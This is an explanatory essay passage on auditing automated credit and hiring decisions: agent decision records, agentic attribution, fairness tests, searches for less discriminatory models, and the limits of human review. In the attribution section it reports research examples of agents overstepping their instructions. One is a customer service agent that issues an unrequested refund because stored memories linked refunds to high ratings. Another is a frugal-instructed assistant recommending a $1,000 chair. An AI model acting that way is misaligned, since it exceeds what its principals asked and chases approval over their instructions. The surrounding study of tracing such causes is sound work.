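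Reaching the target doesn't guarantee her a loan. If she pays down her cards by borrowing elsewhere, her other debts will rise, and the lender may have changed its model by the time she reapplies. But she learns more from a target of 45% than from "card balances too high", which may be all that a US notice contains.

### What an agent's decision record needs

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all take the inputs on file as given, but the invented lender's agent also decides what goes on file. If it rejects the applicant with two jobs because it never asked for her bank statements, SHAP might correctly show that low income raised her predicted risk, but not that the agent had missed her second job.

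To explain that decision later, the lender needs a record of how the agent built the file. The record could contain:

| Part of the record | Example from the rejected file |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The application stating an income of $3,900, and the payslip showing $3,100 |
| Tool calls and results | The credit report as the bureau returned it that day, and the 12% score |
| Versions | The language model, its instructions and settings, and the scoring model in use |
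| Stored notes | A note from an earlier case saying that payslips from this employer are reliable |
| Alternatives | A request for bank statements, which the agent could have made at step 2 |
| Rule applied | Reject if the predicted chance of default is above 10% |

Most of this comes from the trace, the log of the agent's messages, tool calls, results and notes. The lender has to save the actual results because a credit report may look different a month later. It needs the versions because a vendor may update the language model, and the same file could then produce a different decision. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications and the information used to evaluate them for 25 months, so that is a natural minimum for the rest of the record.

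The record of alternatives is the hardest to get right. Software can log which tools the agent had available at each step and which one it called. The agent can also write down the options it considered, but a language model's account of its own reasons can be convincing and wrong. The software log is safer evidence, though it shows only what the agent could have done.

An employee handling a complaint could use the record to spot the gap between $3,900 and $3,100 and ask for the missing statements. She could also test a suspected cause by rerunning step 2 with the saved inputs. If the agent asked for statements in 12 of 50 runs with the stored note in its input and 43 of 50 without it, the note probably had a large effect, and the lender would have reason to look for other files in which the agent read it.

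### Tracing an agent's action to its source

Testing every note and message this way would take a long time. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a faster method, agentic attribution, for finding the likely causes of an action. It works on any action, including one that causes no visible error. In their example, a customer asks only for information about a delayed delivery, and an AI customer service agent immediately issues a refund. The customer may be delighted, so the log shows no failure, but the agent acted on a memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

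The method first divides the trace into components, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory or a tool result. It then shows them to the language model one at a time, in their original order, and measures how likely the model is to produce the action that the agent eventually took:

gᵢ = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

A large gain gᵢ means that component i made the action much more likely. Suppose the probability of a refund is 2% after the customer's question, rises to 40% after the retrieved memory, and reaches 50% after the delivery status. The memory's gain is ln(0.40 / 0.02) = 3.0, while the delivery status's is only ln(0.50 / 0.40) = 0.22, so the memory is probably the main cause. These figures are invented, and the probability of an agent's exact wording would be far smaller, but the method depends only on the ratios.

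The next stage searches that component for the responsible sentence. It combines two measurements, again based on the action's log probability. The first is how far the log probability falls when the sentence is removed. The second is the log probability with the sentence alone, minus the log probability with the full context up to that point.

Suppose the memory includes the sentence "Refund issued, customer gave top rating". Removing it cuts the probability from 40% to 4%, which scores ln(0.40 / 0.04) = 2.30. The sentence alone gives a probability of 20%, which scores ln(0.20 / 0.40) = −0.69, so its total is 1.61. Removing another sentence, "Customer prefers email", barely changes the probability, and that sentence alone gives a probability of only 1%, so its total is about −3.7.

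Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight scenarios of their own, using the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both to act and to measure the probabilities. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice, had helped earn $800. In another, a delivery agent moved a parcel from the front door to the garage because of heavy rain. The highest-scoring sentences were the stored entries for heavy rain and high risk, which its instructions told it to act on. The method can also help confirm that an agent made a decision for the right reason.

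Five people independently marked the sentences they thought had led to each action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The method's top-ranked sentence was correct 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for two existing methods, one of which removes each sentence in turn. The method's top three sentences always included a correct one.

These results are promising but are only weak evidence about loan files. The percentages match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the advantage over the other methods may be only two cases. Requiring all five people to agree also favours obvious causes. The test measures agreement with human readers, who could be wrong about what influenced the model. The researchers caution that interpreting the scores automatically in large real-world systems will need further work.

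The first stage also depends on the order of events, because it uses only the order that occurred, while SHAP averages over every order. In the two-input loan example, if income came first, it would get 0.15 and card use 0.25, although SHAP gives income the larger share. Similarly, if a memory influences an agent only in combination with a later message, the message may get most of the credit.

A missing action is harder to trace. The invented lender's agent never asked for bank statements, so there is no request to attribute. The lender could instead compare the probability of asking with the probability of scoring the file immediately, and see which component made immediate scoring relatively more likely. This requires access to the language model's probabilities for text the lender chooses. A vendor may not provide them, and the lender would then have to go back to rerunning the step with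 and without each suspect note.

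## The view that systems should be judged by tested outcomes

A trace can show that the agent never asked one applicant for her bank statements. The lender has to compare many files to find out whether the agent makes this mistake more often in group B. Supporters of outcome testing would make such comparisons the main condition for letting a system decide. They would accept a model that nobody can interpret if tests showed how it treats each group and the lender fixed any disparity it couldn't justify.

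### Why software is easier to test than people

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) compares software with the people whose decisions it replaces. A hiring manager accused of discrimination may lie about why she chose one candidate over another. She may also not know, since psychological research suggests that people often construct their reasons afterwards. She can only guess whether she would have hired a woman with the same file, but a firm can test this in its software by changing the entry for sex and running the file again.

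The paper distinguishes the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which builds the screener from past cases. People choose the cases, the target and the inputs the trainer may use, and an investigator can examine those choices. For example, if a police force trains its model on arrest numbers, the screener will favour applicants who are likely to make many arrests over those who would build rapport with the community. The investigator could retrain the model on another target and see how much any gap between groups shrinks.

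This works only if the firm keeps the training data and both programs. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this, and they warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect.

Only half of this argument applies to AI agents. The lender can rerun its agent on altered files, testing each one several times because the output varies. But another company trained the language model, so the lender can't inspect the training data or try a different training target.

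Testing final decisions does have one advantage over reading the scoring model. The scorecard didn't show that the agent asked fewer people in group B for bank statements, but comparing approval rates would have.

### What happened when lenders automated

The best evidence that automation can narrow racial gaps comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, through which private lenders issued more than $800 billion in loans to small US businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each loan was a fixed percentage of the firm's payroll. The government guaranteed the loans in full, so lenders had no financial reason to avoid applicants who might not repay. But they had far more applications than they could handle and had to choose whom to serve first.

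*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) followed a number of smaller banks that automated their loan processing during the programme. Their share of loans to Black-owned firms, initially 4.4%, rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate. Some of the increase came from automated banks making smaller loans and serving different areas, but the effect was still 4.3 points after adjusting for such factors. The effect was larger in places with more anti-Black prejudice, as measured by racist Google searches and other indicators, which suggests that automation also prevented some discrimination by staff.

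A second comparison used about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace sent to different lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than other firms to get the loan from conventional lenders. There was no gap at fintechs, which are lenders that rely heavily on software.

The software in this study checked payrolls and processed applications, but it didn't predict who would repay, which is the harder part of ordinary lending. The researchers also had to infer most owners' race, though the results held among borrowers who had reported their own. One author works for a company that sells document analysis to lenders. Still, checking income is one of the main tasks of the invented lender's agent. The agent also decides whom to ask for more documents, and bias could return through those decisions.

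Automation has done less to reduce disparities in mortgage prices. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) compared the interest rates paid by borrowers of equivalent risk and estimated that Black and Latino borrowers paid over $450 million a year extra. The disparity was about as large at fintechs as at other lenders on mortgages backed by the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It was smaller at fintechs on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) between 2009 and 2015, and on FHA-insured refinancing loans in 2018 and 2019. Taking staff out of pricing decisions doesn't equalise prices if the software charges some groups more, for instance because they are less likely to shop around.

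Better predictions can also help a disadvantaged group even if its share of bad outcomes stays the same. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a simulation of pre-trial detention in New York in which using an algorithm could have reduced the number of people jailed by 42% with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would have benefited most.

### Four tests and the data they require

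A lender that wants to test its own system can choose among several comparisons:

| Test | What the lender compares | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | Approval rates in each group | Every applicant's group |
| Error rates | Share of good applicants rejected in each group | Whether rejected people would have repaid |
| Calibration | Defaults among borrowers with the same predicted risk | Borrowers' groups and repayments |
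| Paired test | Decisions on two versions of one file | Nothing about real applicants' groups |

Groups with different default rates can't have equal results on every fairness measure, so the lender should decide in advance which result would make it change the model.

To test calibration, the lender might take 500 borrowers from each group with a predicted default risk of 9%. If 45 of them default in group A and 28 in group B, the estimate is right for group A but too high for group B, whose actual rate is 5.6%. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The lender has probably been rejecting some people in group B whose real risk was below its 10% cut-off.

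A looser version of this test can mislead. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. One lender considered a model low-risk if the gaps between groups in its predictions were no larger than the gaps in their past default rates. A model could pass by assigning everyone in one group that group's average risk, even though it would then reject the group's safest applicants along with the rest.

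Paired tests have a different weakness, because they detect only the effect of whatever the tester changes. The postcode model described earlier approved far fewer people in group B, but it would pass every test that swapped applicants' names because it never used names.

### How many cases a test needs

Small gaps are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose the lender's true approval rates are 60% for group A and 57% for group B. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap (the significance level). The number of applicants it needs in each group is approximately:

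n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.57, the required sample is about 4,200 per group. For the invented lender's original gap, 60% against 42%, it is about 120 per group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample.

A lender with 300 applicants per group would detect the three-point gap only about 12% of the time, so it could conclude very little from a finding of "no significant difference". For a lender with a million applicants per group, even a gap of 0.2 points would be statistically significant, so it also needs a rule about how large a gap matters in practice.

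Paired tests need far fewer cases because both versions of a file have the same income and debts. Suppose the system approves only the group A version in 4% of pairs and only the group B version in 1%. The gap is again three points, but about 430 pairs are enough to detect it. This assumes that the system gives the same answer each time it processes the same file. If an agent's answers vary, the lender needs more pairs or repeated runs.

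### Estimating race from names and addresses

Most of these tests require the lender to know who belongs to which group. Black and colleagues report that US lenders generally lack applicants' race except for mortgages. Many estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which a CFPB white paper had described as a way to run such tests. The method combines two kinds of population data:

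P(group given surname and area) ∝ P(group given surname) × P(area given group)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 60% to group A. Her neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 members of group B and 1 in every 10,000 members of group A. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 for group B and 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 for group A, so the chance that she belongs to group B is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%.

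Even a fairly accurate method can distort the result. Suppose the invented lender assigns each of its 2,000 applicants to the likelier group and is right 80% of the time in both groups. The effect depends on whom it gets wrong:

| | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| Inferred groups, errors unrelated to approval | 56.4% | 45.6% | 0.81 |
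| Inferred groups, errors related to neighbourhood | 62% | 40% | 0.65 |

In the second row, the errors mix the two groups, which shrinks the measured gap enough that the lender appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule. In the third row, the errors make the gap look larger than it is. The 200 members of group B whom the method misclassifies as group A live in richer areas, and the lender approves 60% of them, compared with 37.5% of the other 800. The 200 members of group A whom it misclassifies as group B live in poorer areas, and the lender approves 50% of them.

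The lender can check its estimates of race against the race that mortgage applicants have stated, if those applicants resemble its other applicants. Other traits are harder to infer. One participant in the interviews by Black and colleagues said disability data was much harder to collect, and another said testing mostly covered race and sex.

### Repairing a scoring model

If a test reveals a disparity, the lender can change the data, the training or the cut-off.

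Reweighting the data changes how much each past case counts. In the earlier example of applicants with a gap in employment, the lender had too few records from group B for its lower risk to show. If each of group B's 200 borrowers counts 4.75 times, the group carries as much weight as group A, and the model approves everyone with a gap, which is right for group B but too lenient for group A. Chance also affects the result more, because group B's eight defaults now count as 38.

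A constraint in training makes the model pay for disparity as well as for inaccurate predictions:

minimise prediction error + λ × gap in approval rates

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As the lender raises λ, the gap narrows but the model becomes less accurate. Training requires data on past applicants' groups, but the finished model doesn't need that data for new applicants.

The simplest repair is to keep the model unchanged and set a separate cut-off for each group. The lender might reject applicants from group A above a predicted risk of 10% and those from group B above 13%. This narrows the gap directly. But if two applicants each had a risk of 11%, the lender would reject the one from group A and approve the one from group B solely because of their groups. That is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment, even though its purpose is to reduce disparate impact. A new cut-off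 for everyone avoids this problem but may not narrow the gap much.

The same legal difficulty can block a more accurate model. If the model could use group membership, it would learn that an employment gap signals much less risk in group B than in group A. Kleinberg and colleagues give a similar example from college admissions, where teachers' letters may be biased against one group. Only an algorithm given applicants' race can learn that members of this group do better in college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it.

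The law is less clear about group data that a lender uses only while developing a model. Black and colleagues found that many lenders avoid this use too because they fear a disparate treatment claim, although the researchers think this reading of the law is mistaken. Many lenders also keep the data away from the people who build the models. One engineer described a firm where the builders learned only that they had to change a model, without seeing the test results they needed to work out how.

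### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Another method is to build many models without group data and use it only to choose among them. This relies on model multiplicity, Rudin's point that many different models can be about equally accurate. Such models can still make different decisions about particular people and groups. The lender looks for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves its purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The invented lender could proceed as follows:

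1. It chooses its measures, here AUC for accuracy and the impact ratio for disparity, and decides that it will accept a 1% loss of AUC.
2. It divides its past files into a training set, a comparison set and a final test set.
3. It trains several hundred models, varying the random seed, the sample of past loans, the inputs and the settings.
4. It discards any model that loses more than 1% of the current model's AUC on the comparison set.
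5. From the rest, it picks the model with the highest impact ratio.
6. It runs that model on the final test set, because the winner of a large contest has usually had some luck.

The comparison set might give these results for the current model and three of the candidates:

| Model | AUC | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.780 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
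| New random seed | 0.781 | 60% | 44% | 0.73 |
| Rent payments in place of postcode | 0.778 | 59% | 49% | 0.83 |
| No postcode or job tenure | 0.768 | 58% | 50% | 0.86 |

The lender picks the model with rent payments. If it had accepted no loss of accuracy, it would have had to choose the model with the new seed, which has a ratio of 0.73. With a 2% tolerance, it could have chosen the last model.

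Lenders disagree about this tolerance. Some participants told Black and colleagues that their firms trained thousands of candidate models and accepted a loss of 1% or 2%. Others described firms that would accept none. One vendor pointed out that lenders often let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they couldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The question is fair, but a lender might answer that it tolerates slippage only because retraining is expensive.

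Most participants described a much cruder search called drop-one analysis, in which the lender removes one input at a time and retrains the model. It often fails on complex models because the remaining inputs can supply much of the same information. Lenders may also feel less pressure to search now that the CFPB has removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. But Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself as prohibiting disparate impact.

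### An exact search

Random retraining can find a better model, but it can't show that none exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, turned the search into an optimisation problem:

minimise the gap between groups, subject to

- share of good applicants rejected ≤ the current model's share
- share of defaulters approved ≤ the current model's share

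The experiments measured the gap as the difference between groups in the share of good applicants rejected. The solver counts actual mistakes instead of using the smooth approximations common in machine learning. It searches all linear models (those that add up weighted inputs), ruling out whole families at a time. It can therefore return a better model or prove that no linear model does better on the data.

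The researchers tried this in 18 audits, using three public datasets and two types of starting model. They also varied the conditions, for example by lowering the repayment rate. On FICO's home equity data, one audit cut the gap from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points, and the new model made slightly fewer mistakes of both kinds. The groups were people with short and long credit records. Record length is not a protected trait, though lenders' internal audits use it as a stand-in for one.

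All 18 audits found an alternative on the data used for the search, and the improvement carried over to new data in 15 of them. Some gains were tiny because the starting model had a gap of less than one point. The method is also less conclusive for boosted trees and neural networks, because a better model of those types could exist even when no better linear model does.

### How far a search can go

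*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and that firms should therefore have to look for one. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) supports part of this claim. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 900 in group A and 800 in group B would repay. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people. It could equalise the approval rates by rejecting 100 applicants from group A who would repay, and it would still approve 94% of all applicants who would repay and none who would default.

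For any model that performs worse than this, there is therefore a rule that approves the groups at equal rates and is at least as accurate. Real models do much worse. The model that Gillis and colleagues started from in the FICO example rejected more than half of the good applicants. So a lender can't argue that the groups' different repayment rates make its disparity mathematically unavoidable. But the ideal rule depends on knowing who will repay, so the lender may be unable to build it.

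The paper also shows why good results on existing data can't establish that an alternative is genuine. Someone could write a rule that approves everyone in the old files who repaid, and the same share of each group in the new files. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old files and produce equal approval rates in the new ones, but it would be useless for the next applicant. A court would have to judge whether a proposed model could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants.

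Finding the least discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computation. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. But they also prove that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model close to the best one, so the difficulty does little to justify not searching.

In their experiments with simple retraining, the researchers repeatedly trained up to 100 models and kept the one with the smallest gap on a comparison set. On a dataset about predicting income, the gap on new data fell by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and about 1 for random forests. On a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, retraining brought no reliable improvement. The chosen model often didn't have the smallest gap on new data. A firm that searches honestly will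 therefore reject some models that later prove less discriminatory, and the researchers caution against punishing it for that.

According to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a lender can stop searching when training one more model would cost more than the likely improvement is worth. If training costs $200 and the lender values each percentage point off the gap at $20,000, it should stop when the expected improvement falls below 0.01 points. The lender can't know the expected improvement, so the paper's method calculates an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. The lender could show this limit to a court as evidence that it searched long enough. On public credit and housing data, the gains shrank to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten.

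The result applies only to repeating the same training procedure. In the hypothetical lender's search, the new seed raised the impact ratio by 0.03, while replacing the postcode with rent payments raised it by 0.13. Retraining with sixty more seeds might never have produced the larger gain.

### Equal rates and unjust individual decisions

A lender can approve groups at equal rates and still treat individuals badly. For example, it could raise group B's rate by approving applicants at random, including many who couldn't repay. *The Arity of Disparity* (Caro and Nelson, 2024) notes that the traditional search for alternatives considers only whether groups get equal decisions. Gillis and colleagues also limit errors, which rules out the random approvals because they would increase the share of defaulters who are approved.

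Averages can also hide a disparity in smaller groups. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from White men, White women, Black men and Black women. It approves 70% of White men and Black women, and 50% of White women and Black men. The approval rate is 60% for each race and each sex. Testing the four combinations separately would reveal the gap, but each subgroup needs its own large sample.

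Even a good replacement model can make some people worse off. The model that uses rent payments approves 490 people from group B instead of 420, but it might approve 150 whom the old model rejected and reject 80 whom the old model approved. Those 80 people could object that the old model was about as accurate and would have given them a loan, and the rise in their group's approval rate doesn't address that objection.

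Supporters of outcome testing can reply that the old model was just as arbitrary towards the 150. Any choice between two equally accurate models favours some people over others, and the smaller disparity at least gives the lender a reason for its choice. That is a good defence of the new model, but it doesn't excuse a mistake in a particular file, such as a missed second job.

The lender can use multiplicity to find some of the doubtful cases by running each rejected file through several of the candidate models that met its accuracy requirement. If half of them would approve the applicant, her data aren't enough to decide the case, and the lender could ask for more documents or give the file to a loan officer. If they all reject her, the decision could still be wrong because her second job was missed, and every model would have used the same incorrect income.

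## The view that a person must have the last word, and how reviewers perform

Supporters of human review would let software collect documents, score files and recommend a result, but would give a person the authority to overrule it. A loan officer, for example, could phone an applicant and learn in a minute about a second job that every model missed.

### What a person can add

A reviewer can notice what a file leaves out. If the file shows an income of $3,100 and years of rent payments of $1,900, a loan officer may suspect a second income and ask about it. A doctor who reviews treatment requests may see from a letter that the usual drug would harm this patient. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes the general argument for this discretion. Software applies rules set in advance, whereas an official can respond to circumstances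 nobody foresaw.

A human reviewer can also answer for the decision. Her employer can retrain or dismiss her, and a court can question her. If the applicant appeals, she can consider new facts and change the result. An agent could read the same appeal, but if a stored note caused its original mistake, it might repeat it.

Discretion also gives reviewers room to discriminate. The results of Howell and colleagues suggest that automation prevented some discrimination by bank staff, so giving staff the last word could bring it back. The case for human review therefore depends on how often reviewers correct mistakes and how often they add their own.

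### Three forms of review and the rules behind them

In the strictest form, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it. If the invented lender receives 10,000 applications a month and an officer spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take about 1,670 hours, enough work for ten or eleven full-time employees. Some US states require approval only when a health insurer wants to refuse care. California does, and Washington, Texas and Arizona also bar AI alone from refusing care as medically unnecessary, according to Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. Colorado has its own right to human review.

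In a looser form of oversight, a supervisor watches the system and can stop it. She might halt the lender's agent if group B's approval rate fell from 42% to 30% in a week. This protects later applicants, but she doesn't read each file, so she can't help someone whose income is recorded wrongly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes mainly this approach to high-risk systems, which include those that score people's credit or screen job applicants. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

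In the third form, a person reviews a case only after someone appeals. This costs the firm least, but the applicant has to suspect a mistake and have time to challenge it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

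The word "solely" seemed to let a bank buy a score, have a clerk sign the refusal, and call the decision human. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. If the invented lender were European, it therefore couldn't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve all the scoring model's recommendations.

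Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". The guidance on meaningful review generally calls for a reviewer who can overrule the system, understands it and considers all the relevant information. But none of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely, and Green argues that people seldom provide the protection these policies assume.

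### What reviewers do with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a biased hiring system. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 participants recruited online. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention.

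Participants first chose without any AI advice. They then saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers simulated the recommendations, basing the moderate bias on the preferences of real language models. For high-status jobs such as construction manager, the results were:

| AI advice | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
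|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Recommends only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the extreme bias only slightly. Those who rated the advice as poor also shifted towards it in some conditions. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing tended to pick more candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The increase was about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

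The experiment probably overstates how easily an employer's staff would follow biased advice. Because the four candidates were equally good, a participant lost nothing by using the AI to break the tie. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the results don't show whether people would catch an obvious mistake. But many real applicants are hard to rank, and a reviewer who sees one file at a time can't notice that the recommendations favour a group. Professional scepticism may not help much. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced, sceptical recruiters sometimes accepted inconsistent AI advice.

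Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. A reviewer may miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow a recommendation despite evidence against it. In one of Green's examples, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they really were.

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting a tool's advice. US judges often reject a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than White ones with the same score. A judge may have good reasons that the score doesn't reflect, so not every override is a mistake, but the racial difference is harder to defend.

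Studies that Green cites found that giving reviewers explanations didn't improve their use of predictions and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. But staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many of their algorithm's errors. Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and would then put that evidence to public review.

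A firm can collect such evidence from its own staff with a design like the one in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which studies recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The recruiters can choose whether to look at AI recommendations. The study compares the gender balance of the AI's list with that of the candidates chosen by recruiters who checked the list and by those who skipped it. It also counts separately the candidates recruiters accepted from the list and those they later found by searching, so a firm could see at which stage a bias entered. Recruiters who choose to check the list may differ from those who skip it, but a firm could avoid this problem by deciding at random who sees the list.

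### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose the lender's system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 400 wrong. Reviewers look at all of them. They catch 30% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverse 2% of the correct ones:

- Errors corrected: 0.30 × 400 = 120
- Errors created: 0.02 × 9,600 = 192

The lender ends up with 472 errors instead of 400. The reviewers are far more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a correct one, but there are 24 times as many correct ones. Review reduces the total only if

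catch rate / false reversal rate > correct decisions / wrong decisions

With these figures, the catch rate must be more than 24 times the false reversal rate. Reviewers who mistakenly reverse 2% of correct decisions would need to catch 48% of the wrong ones to break even. Reviewers who catch 30% of the wrong ones would break even only if they reversed no more than 1.25% of the correct ones.

Whether reviewers help also depends on how often the system is wrong. The original reviewers would improve a system that gets 10% of decisions wrong, correcting 300 errors and creating 180. They break even when the system gets 6.25% wrong, and below that rate they create more errors than they correct. A lender therefore needs to measure its reviewers again after it upgrades its model.

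The number of reversals is a poor guide to how well reviewers perform. Some regulators' guidance treats a process as automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. The reviewers in the example reverse 312 decisions and add 72 errors, while perfect reviewers would reverse 400 and remove every error. Yet both groups agree with the system about 96% or 97% of the time. To tell good reviewers from bad ones, the lender could mix in files whose correct result it already knows and check which ones its staff get right.

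Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. An insurer might consider it worse to refuse necessary treatment than to pay for unnecessary treatment. If people review only refusals, they can't create new wrongful refusals. Suppose the insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly, and its reviewers have the same success rates. They would approve 30 patients who needed the care and 18 who didn't. If they also reviewed approvals, they could refuse care that the system had correctly approved. This is a good argument for the state laws that require human judgement only for denials.

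Review can lower the total number of wrong decisions and still widen the disparity between groups. If group A and group B each have 200 wrong decisions, and reviewers catch 40% of them in group A but only 20% in group B, 120 remain in group A and 160 in group B. The lender needs to test its reviewers by group, as it tests its model.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A lender can have people review only the cases where the system's decision is least certain. With its 10% cut-off, the invented lender might send reviewers everyone whose predicted default risk is between 9% and 11%, and let software decide the rest. An agent could also refer a file to a reviewer when repeated runs produce different decisions, or when it finds documents that contradict each other.

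Referral helps because it concentrates the errors. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 files fall within the band, and these include 240 of the 400 errors. The same reviewers now correct 72 errors and create 35, a net improvement of 37. They also read a fifth as many files. If the extra time per file helps them catch half of the 240 errors, they correct 120 and still create only 35.

Breast cancer screening is a successful example. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which included about 106,000 women, software rated each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every image. In the 2025 results, radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so only part of the gain came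 from distributing the work better. The radiologists could also see the whole image, whereas a loan officer may see only the facts the agent collected.

In the lending example, the other 160 errors never reach a person because the system was confident about them. Confidence usually measures how far a prediction is from the cut-off, or how often repeated runs agree, not whether the inputs are true. The applicant with the missing second job has a predicted risk of 12%, just outside the band, and an applicant with a larger error in her income might get 25%, further outside it. Running the agent again with the same incomplete file may well produce the same answer.

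A biased estimate can keep applicants from one group out of the band. In the earlier calibration example, applicants from group B with a predicted risk of 9% had an actual risk of 5.6%. If the model overstates their risk by the same proportion elsewhere, a predicted risk of 14% corresponds to an actual risk of about 8.7%. The lender should approve such an applicant, but the system rejects her without referring her to a reviewer. People from group B therefore have less access to review in the cases where the model is most unfair to them.

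To find these errors, the lender can send reviewers a random sample of the confident decisions. At the error rate assumed here, about eight in a sample of 400 would be wrong. If the reviewers catch only 30% of those, they will find two or three, and the lender will think its system is much better than it is. So reviewers need to check the sample more carefully than ordinary files, for example by calling the applicant or her employer.

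### Cigna, UnitedHealth and the conditions of review

US health insurance shows what can happen to review when a firm has reasons to keep it short. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system compared diagnoses with a list of procedures that Cigna would pay for, and doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. Cigna disputes this account and calls PxDx simple sorting technology rather than AI. Patients have sued. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that they allege a pace of about one denial a second.

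The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, an algorithm from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that the company used these estimates to cut off care for elderly patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health programme for older people. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at the age of 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

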